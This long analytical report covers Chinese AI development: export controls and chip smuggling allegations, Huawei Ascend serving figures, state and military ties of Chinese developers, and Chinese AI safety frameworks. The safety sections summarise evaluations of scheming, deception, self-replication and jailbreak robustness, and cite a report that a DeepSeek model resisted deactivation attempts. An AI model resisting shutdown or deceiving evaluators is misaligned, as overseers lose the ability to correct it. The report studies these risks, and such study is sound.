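In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to vetted Chinese buyers in exchange for a cut of the sales, but it continued to withhold the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. But in January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told customs to tell companies not to buy the H200, according to DW. Deliveries were still stuck in May because of customs disputes and Washington's demands to control how buyers used the chips, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. It is unclear whether many H200s have arrived since.

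Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which was largely legal. US investigators suspect that some data-centre companies in the region both rented out chips and smuggled them.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and inspected its premises in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, an investigation that October claimed that Megaspeed had helped move around $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the ban. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission.

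The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The US government then confirmed a criminal investigation in a statement that announced no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Four government agencies had wanted to blacklist it, but the Commerce Department had not done so, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. The $2 billion is therefore a serious but unproven allegation.

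The Commerce Department restricted overseas rental with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit equals roughly 750 H100s but only about 86 Rubins, slightly more than one Nvidia rack holds.

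A developer limited to 750 H100s would need about five months to repeat V3's final training run, and V3 is a small model by 2026 standards. Splitting the work between sites doesn't get around the limit, because connected data centres count as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Hiring an intermediary doesn't either, because the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content.

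The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. Officials will judge applications case by case, so how much capacity Chinese developers lose depends on how many licences the officials grant.

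The first effects came quickly. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to reports cited by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Bloomberg found spare capacity in the region, which suggests some Chinese customers had left.

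### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters also reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The model has roughly three trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that month instead. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

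Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source partly blamed American defences against distillation for the delay so far. The rule took effect only in the second half of the month when Z.ai had planned to release the model, so it can't be the main reason Z.ai fell behind, though it may well be the reason for any further delay.

Moonshot could suffer more because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, and one person estimated that Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. If American developers kept their current pace, doubling the interval could put Moonshot up to six months further behind them just before each release. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

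All of this comes from anonymous sources, and several details come from only one. People at a delayed company also have a reason to blame the US government instead of a failed training run. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete loss of access, which licences might prevent.

### DeepSeek's figures for Ascend

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on the 950DT. It also released figures from that afternoon's busiest period, when the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* compares these figures with DeepSeek's figures for an unnamed rival.

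| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed per user | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Industry observers think the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, which would fit the results. The B200 has about twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and four to five times its arithmetic speed, and the rival's revenue per chip falls between those ratios, at 2.7 times the 950DT's.

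DeepSeek calculated the revenue from its off-peak prices. It didn't publish the cost of the chips, electricity or maintenance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. The Ascend system would be the better investment if its cost per chip-hour were less than 37% of its rival's. The workload also favoured Huawei's chips, because DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input. A service with more varied requests would do more arithmetic for each answer, which Huawei's chips are weaker at.

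Other companies can use the code, but they have to add their own systems for storing earlier input and balancing traffic, according to udn's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek hasn't committed itself to Huawei.

### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that Ascend chips can serve a strong model to large numbers of users, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on Ascend. A Beijing commentator drew that conclusion in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, where he described the release as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips".

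A company can serve a model by putting a complete copy on each of several small groups of chips and sending each request to whichever group is free. If a chip fails, a few users wait while another group takes over. A trained model's parameters are numbers that any chip with suitable software can use, even if a different kind of chip produced them.

Training is one calculation spread over thousands of chips. At each step, the chips process examples, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and combine their results before any of them can continue, so one slow chip delays all the others. They must also keep far more data in memory than when running a finished model. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 fails once every five years, a failure occurs somewhere in the cluster every four or five hours, and the system must recover each time without corrupting weeks of work. Small arithmetic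 errors that a user would never notice in a finished model can also build up until the training run fails.

Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers at its offices, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips instead and kept Huawei's for serving the model.

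That attempt used older chips, and Huawei expects wider use of its new systems for training in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*. Meituan claims to have trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors, which suggests that such training may already be possible. However, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Neither claim has independent confirmation. A developer could make a much stronger case by publishing how many Ascend chips it used, how many hours they ran, their utilisation and how often they failed.

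### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is what China lacks most. Qian accepts that China has abundant electricity but argues this can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because the controls restrict its most important ways of increasing output. Moonshot expects longer gaps between models, which supports the argument because the company knows its own needs firsthand.

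Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and forced Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. A Hindustan Times opinion article, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, made this case in August 2025, after Z.ai produced a strong model despite being on the Entity List. Part of its evidence was that the model ran on only eight Nvidia chips, but that doesn't show how many Z.ai needed to train it. Huawei's growing revenue and DeepSeek's willingness to rewrite its software for Ascend are better evidence.

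Greater efficiency helps Chinese developers reach a given level of capability sooner, but it doesn't by itself close the gap with American developers. This is because Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American developers can use the same methods on far more chips.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 complicates both arguments. Chinese officials seem to have refused the chip to avoid the dependence on Nvidia that Huang has long suggested such sales create. They might now want self-sufficiency regardless of US policy, though critics of the controls can answer that years of restrictions made them want it.

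Both sides could be right, because the export controls could keep China behind for the next few years and make it harder to restrain later. The controls will have mattered a great deal if AGI arrives before Huawei can supply enough chips for frontier training, but the Chinese chip industry they encouraged may matter more if AGI arrives in the late 2030s.

The rental rule offers a test, because Moonshot trains on rented foreign chips while DeepSeek will soon have a large supply of Huawei's. If Moonshot slows down sharply after February 2027 and DeepSeek doesn't, that would show both that access to Nvidia chips matters and that Ascend is becoming a substitute. If both slow down, the supporters' case is stronger. If neither does, compute was less of a constraint than either company's public position suggests. The comparison will be imperfect, because American developers are tightening their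 defences against distillation at the same time, and DeepSeek may have Nvidia chips that outsiders don't know about.

The ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's is probably the most informative number over a longer period. A fall from 25 to 10 by 2028 would be strong evidence that the controls aren't containing Chinese production. To show that the controls caused the growth, critics would also need evidence that SMIC and CXMT sped up because of them and not because of subsidies Beijing would have paid anyway.

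### Huawei on the four criteria

Huawei doesn't meet the capability criterion, since its models serve mainly to demonstrate its chips. It has the engineers and revenue to keep improving those chips, but it depends on SMIC to make them and on an undisclosed source for memory. It has had little influence on safety practice so far.

Huawei's claim to significance rests on its partial control of China's supply of computing power. DeepSeek's code also runs on Nvidia chips. According to TechRadar, several Chinese chipmakers support TileLang, the programming language DeepSeek promotes for Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes it easier to switch between chips. Huawei's hold on Chinese developers will therefore be strongest while foreign chips are hard to get and its Chinese rivals can't produce enough. SMIC and CXMT may deserve almost as much attention, because a shortage at either would limit Huawei's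 output however good its designs are.

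## Ties between Chinese developers, the state and the military

American officials defend the chip controls partly by arguing that Chinese AI companies help China's armed forces. Press reports often call such companies "state-linked" or "military-linked", which can mean any of four relationships. A company can have one without the others, and each requires different evidence.

| Relation | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that falls short |
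|---|---|---|
| Legal duties to the state | The text of the law, plus an order or court record to show its use | The law alone, as proof that a company handed something over |
| State shareholding or subsidy | Registers and accounts that give sums and voting rights | The name of a state investor |
| Sales to the military | A contract or award notice naming the company as supplier | A tender that mentions its model |
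| State direction of research | Instructions, assigned projects or funding tied to research goals | A company's praise for national policy |

### Legal duties and state shareholding

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to delete banned content, keep logs and report incidents, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). These duties are a serious consideration for a foreign ministry deciding whether to send data to a Chinese company, but they don't help it choose between Chinese companies because they apply to all of them. Alibaba points out that American companies operating in China must also obey local law.

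Alibaba not only follows Chinese content rules but also sells other companies a tool called Green AI, which filters text, images, voice and video to meet those rules. Selling it is a commercial decision to help with censorship, though the tool has no obvious military purpose.

State shareholding is easier to establish but easy to misread, because control depends on votes. A "golden share" is a small stake with special rights, such as a board seat. Companies backed by a fund that China's internet regulator set up hold golden shares in two Alibaba subsidiaries, including the video service Youku. These shares give the state influence over video and other content platforms, but they are weak evidence of influence over Qwen. At DeepSeek, a national state fund has a vote that most other new investors lack, but Liang still controls the partnership that holds their stake.

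### Z.ai and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai and nine related companies to its Entity List in a rule published on 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The department said that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. This explanation includes no contract, customer or weapon, so it is unclear whether the department was alleging sales to the military, state direction of research or both.

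The test for listing is also broad. According to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the list, a company qualifies if it poses a risk of "being or becoming involved" in activities contrary to US interests. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can block its removal.

In a statement that Geopolitechs translated, Z.ai replied on 15 January that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. The Edge Malaysia reports that suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to a listed company, and that the department generally refuses one. The listing did not stop Z.ai from releasing some of the strongest open-weight models, though the company's dependence on others' chips suggests that the effect was not negligible.

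The public record doesn't settle who is right about the military. The committee may have had classified evidence, which outsiders can't assess. The listing is fairly weak evidence of what Z.ai has done, though it does determine what the company can legally buy.

Some entries are unrelated to the armed forces. In November 2026 the department listed Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, because of a significant risk that it could be involved in diverting advanced chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal*. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

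### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The June 2026 edition has 188 entities and, apart from a February version that the Pentagon withdrew, was the first to give a reason for each, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). The reasons below are from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). SASAC supervises state-owned companies, MIIT is the industry ministry, and the PLA is the People's Liberation Army.

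| Company | Stated ties |
|---|---|
| Tencent | PLA (indirect) |
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
| Huawei | SASAC (indirect), MIIT (direct) |
| CXMT | SASAC (indirect), MIIT (direct and indirect) |
| SMIC | Indirectly owned by SASAC |

Only Tencent's entry mentions the armed forces, and it is one sentence without details. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, while Alibaba and Baidu were new.

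The notice doesn't name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance or Xiaomi. This doesn't clear them, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. (Xiaomi won its removal from a predecessor list in 2021 after going to court.)

The law's definition of a military company is much wider than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It includes "military-civil fusion contributors", named after the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Congress widened this category in 2024, so a company can now qualify through affiliation with SASAC or by receiving the Chinese government's "Single Champion" award for leading manufacturers.

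The evidence is clearest in Alibaba's case, because the Pentagon had to submit its public record, mostly news reports, to a court. As evidence of a tie to SASAC, the Pentagon cites Qianxun, a satellite-positioning company that Alibaba set up with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. Alibaba gave up its 50% stake in Qianxun in 2018, but Alibaba executives allegedly still control a large stake, and Alibaba still uses Qianxun's technology. The Pentagon also cites data centres that Alibaba built with the state-owned operator China Mobile. As evidence of a tie to the government, it notes that Alibaba has a representative on MIIT's AI standards committee, as do Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

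Qianxun gives Alibaba a business tie to an arms maker, and is the most serious item Global Voices describes. The committee seat is very weak evidence, since technology companies help write standards in most countries. Neither item shows that Alibaba sold Qwen to the PLA or that the PLA directs its research. Alibaba denies any military affiliation.

The Pentagon has been unable to contract directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). From 2027 it also can't buy their products through third parties. American businesses can still buy from them, though other agencies may base tougher measures on the list.

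### What the courts have decided

Three rulings in August 2026 went at least partly against the Pentagon. On 7 August a judge barred it from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

A week later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court considered the drone maker DJI in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The Pentagon had to show that DJI knowingly received help through science and technology efforts initiated by China's military planning apparatus. Its evidence was that a state planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, plus a news article reporting that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. The court accepted this because the law requires only evidence that a reasonable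 mind might find adequate, a threshold the court called "not high".

DJI succeeded on a different point, which the appeals court sent back to the lower court. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons. The lower court can now examine the classified version.

The third ruling may help the most companies. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. DJI had lost a similar argument because it claimed the listing shut it out of its whole business, which its sales disproved. Hesai instead relied on its automatic exclusion from government contracts, and the court accepted that argument.

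Alibaba also complains that it had no chance to respond, but it sued in California, where the D.C. Circuit's rulings aren't binding. Its only victory so far is narrow. On 26 October a judge stopped the Pentagon from refusing contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba, but did not rule on the listing itself, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. Alibaba was still on the list on 24 November, and the injunction covered no other listed company, according to Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026). Tencent and Baidu had not sued by 8 October.

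These cases are about whether the Pentagon followed the law, so they are a poor guide to a company's real ties. A company with only slight military connections could lose because the threshold is low, and one with strong connections could win because the Pentagon gave it no notice.

### Tenders, patents and papers

Procurement records are better evidence than research papers of what the PLA wants to buy. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and one mentioned Qwen. Norinco had unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters couldn't confirm that all the products described in these documents existed.

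An unnamed US official had given Reuters a much higher count that June, saying that procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The two counts could both be right, because the official's covers more buyers and one tender can mention a model several times. The official also alleged that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence services, but published no documents as evidence.

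A dozen tenders is a small share of the PLA's AI buying. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. That is about 1,400 a year, of which a dozen would be under 1%. The comparison is loose because a tender isn't an award and neither collection includes secret purchases. CSET's notices also predate R1, so they aren't evidence about DeepSeek itself.

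Military use of an open-weight model is not evidence that its developer cooperated, because anyone can download the weights without contacting it. The licence for DeepSeek's R1 allows any use, including military use. If a PLA hospital buys a server with DeepSeek installed, the money goes to the hardware dealer, and DeepSeek may never know about the sale.

The same thing has happened to Meta, an American developer. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the adaptation was not evidence that Meta was working for the PLA.

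Alibaba hosts Qwen4-Max, a closed model, so regular use by a PLA unit would probably mean that Alibaba or a reseller was serving that unit. Anthropic's claim about surveillance footage sent to Kimi also concerns a hosted service. If the claim is right, Moonshot had a user with probable military links, though the company may not have known this.

For an open-weight developer, good evidence of cooperation would be an award notice that names it as supplier, a patent it shares with a military institute, or proof that its engineers adapted the model for the PLA.

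### Checking a claim

Anyone who reads Chinese, or has a competent translator, can check many of these claims:

1. Find the company's full legal name and 18-character registration code in the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, China's official company register. Many unrelated companies have similar names.
2. Trace its shareholders upwards until they are people, listed companies or state bodies. The register gives stakes but often not voting rights, which may appear only in a prospectus.
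3. Look up the tender on the PLA's procurement website and save a copy, because notices can disappear. Check who issued it, what it asks for and whether it requires a particular model or only gives one as an example.
4. Find the award notice and search for the winner in the register. If there is no award notice, the PLA may never have bought anything.
5. Read policy documents in the original, and note who issued them and whether they order something or only encourage it.

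People often mistake a policy goal for an achievement. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but the target doesn't show how widely people will use them. Military-civil fusion is also a goal. The Pentagon cites a Communist Party journal as evidence that Alibaba's investments fit government strategy, but a company can invest in data centres for profit.

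One tender does not show that a programme exists. A single purchase by a military academy could be a trial that ends after a month. Several awards over a few years, from the same command and for related systems, would be much better evidence.

### State influence on staff and strategy

Beijing clearly has power over technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's banking system. Within two weeks, the authorities had halted the $37 billion listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and they later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion for anti-competitive behaviour. They also publicly ordered that Meta's purchase of Manus be unwound.

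Evidence about AI researchers relies much more on unnamed sources. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The same month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Unnamed sources also provided the accounts of officials urging DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips and of instructions not to buy Nvidia's H200. Together these reports make a pattern of state pressure likely, but any one of them could be wrong.

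Most of these measures restrict what companies can sell, buy or disclose. The chip instructions come closest to directing research because they affect which models a developer can train and how quickly, though they do not dictate what developers build.

### The same standard for American laboratories

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If military ties are judged by sales, these four companies' ties are better documented than those of DeepSeek or Moonshot. The contracts don't show that the Pentagon directs the companies' general research. The US government also buys shares in technology companies, and took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

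American AI companies can refuse their military more openly than Chinese ones can. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it sued when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. No Chinese AI developer is known to have challenged its own military in this way. American contracts are also easier to find, so the lack of published PLA contracts with DeepSeek is weaker evidence that none exist than a similar lack would be for an American company.

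### Is there a Chinese AGI project?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, said that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET argue that the Chinese state backs routes to AGI that Americans neglect, such as brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through physical interaction. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a possible future in which Beijing merges its leading developers into one project.

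Chinese authorities do support AGI research. Beijing's city government helped to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. Translators who always choose "AGI" may make Chinese policy sound more ambitious than it is.

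Brookings argues instead that China is running several AI races and emphasising efficiency and adoption. The AI Plus plan supports this view, because its main targets concern the use of AI. The behaviour of the leading developers is stronger evidence. They compete for staff, customers and chips, raise money separately, and publish methods that their rivals copy. A government running a single AGI project would probably pool the scarce chips and stop much of the publishing.

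Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a national AI project. If state grants and sympathetic officials are enough, China has one, and so do several other countries. If a project requires central control of the people and chips needed to reach the frontier, the public evidence that China has one is weak. A secret project remains possible. The shortage of chips among private developers is ambiguous evidence, since export controls and secret government purchases would both cause it.

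Beijing could also start such a project quickly, because it already has legal power and influence over the companies. The clearest early signs would be Huawei chips being diverted from paying customers to one laboratory, senior researchers from rival companies moving to the same institution, and several leading developers saying much less publicly about their work at about the same time.

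## Shanghai AI Laboratory and safety practice in China

Government support in China also extends to AI safety research, and Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the most influential work. It is a state-backed non-profit that trains its own Intern models. These rarely appear in comparisons of frontier models, and the laboratory left them out of its own comparison in 2025. The models' capabilities alone give little reason to follow the laboratory. It is significant because a leading Chinese developer has begun to use the laboratory's definitions of when a model is too dangerous to release.

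### The laboratory's red and yellow lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of human control over AI, and systemic risks, such as AI agents colluding in fraud.

The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome, and serves as an early warning. The two thresholds together place each model in one of three zones.

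| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk |

Assessors choose the zone based on where people will use the model, who or what could cause harm, and what the model can do. The same ability can therefore lead to different zones. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous on a monitored service that can ban users than as a download.

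Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these thresholds to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Nine were American, eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one came from Mistral.

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
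| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Possibly yellow for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | Tested, but given no zone |

No model crossed a red line. But all 18 models are older than GPT-5, so the green result for cyber offence is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually getting worse in newer models.

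The biological and chemical result is the least certain. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling. Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), doesn't settle the question because its five risk areas exclude biological and chemical risks, as well as collusion. It adds harder cyber scenarios and tests of how well one model can persuade another. It also proposes ways to reduce each of the five risks, according to AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*.

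### A version for open-weight models

The laboratory and Concordia AI have since written version 2.0 of the framework. Its precautions for yellow-zone models include checking who the users are, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people deploy the model. A developer can't take any of these precautions for a model that people have downloaded.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion document to deal with this problem, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) keep the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing them at a lower level of capability. They would judge it by the most dangerous version a well-resourced team could make from it. A model is in the green zone only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone stripped out its safeguards. The developer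 should release a yellow-zone model in stages or restrict access to it, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

The document therefore favours precautions taken before release. It describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, and Moonshot says it did this for K3.1 Pro. Filtering has limits too, since a user can supply the missing information later through search or other tools.

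Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. This is sensible, but they recommend a "holistic judgment" of all the factors instead of a separate test for each. That would give a developer that wants to release a model a lot of room to decide that it belongs in the green zone.

The document also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because a developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model that resists shutdown but can't do either to copies on other people's computers.

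Z.ai's involvement is the best evidence of Shanghai AI Laboratory's influence, because a company near the frontier has endorsed the laboratory's thresholds. However, the companion document offers guidance to open-weight developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to holding back any particular model. The laboratory also has some standing with the government. According to China Daily, one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary for the internet regulator's website on China's official AI safety guidance.

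### Other Chinese safety bodies

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's nearest equivalent to UK AISI, but it is a network of existing institutions and has not published comparable tests. Its most visible work has been bringing people together and representing China abroad.

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance that covers 94 kinds of risk in 20 groups, from hate speech to self-replication. They tested 22 models with and without five jailbreaking techniques. Claude models came out safest overall, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models level or close behind. Nearly all the models handled ordinary harmful content well but did much worse on risks from autonomous agents, scientific work and loss of control.

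Jailbreaks changed the models' ranking considerably. Meta's Llama models seemed robust until the researchers tried jailbreaks, whereas Claude was sometimes even harder to misuse under attack than without one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, although one pair of models can't establish that.

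DeepSeek's good result seems to conflict with CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek models were easy to hijack and jailbreak. CAISI tested older models and focused on attacks, while much of the Beijing benchmark covers content that Chinese law already requires developers to filter. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences between models are.

Concordia AI acts as a researcher, convener and paid consultant. Its monitoring platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Its consulting gives it access to companies that rarely publish safety results, but also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

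### What Chinese law requires before release

China checks AI services before release more systematically than the United States does, but mostly for other kinds of harm. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, a provider of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues explain that the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reliable enough.

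A recommended national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into specific tests. It lists 31 risks under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. None of these headings covers help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control, so a model could pass the required assessment without anyone testing it for either. The Measures apply to public services, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

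Other official documents do discuss catastrophic risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the government updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Two bodies under the internet regulator released it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which has a similar name. The government's framework isn't binding, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls its first version a governance "toolbox".

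Official concern has grown faster than the legal duties. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In November 2026, the government warned that the most advanced models were showing signs of escaping human control, which could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

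Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety framework, a published policy for finding and responding to severe risks. California has required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks since January 2026. The change might be fairly easy in China, because the authorities could add new tests to their existing pre-release assessment.

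### The AI Safety Commitments

Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess safety before releasing models, to keep testing them throughout their lifetimes, including by simulating attacks, and to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

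Companies updated the commitments in July 2025 at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Five more companies signed, bringing the total to 22 if all the original signatories stayed. The new text calls for signatories to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is vague enough to cover much milder problems.

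The commitments are voluntary. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote don't specify which dangerous abilities to test for, or what result would oblige a company to delay a release. There is no known public audit of whether the signatories have kept their commitments. A company could run a brief test, keep the result private and truthfully claim to have assessed its model.

Other countries share this weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries and found widespread gaps in verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute co-led the work, and its many contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. The report doesn't rank countries, by design, so it can't show whether China is better or worse than the rest.

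### Which developers have published something

By early December 2026, few Chinese developers were known to have published a frontier safety framework or results on dangerous capabilities.

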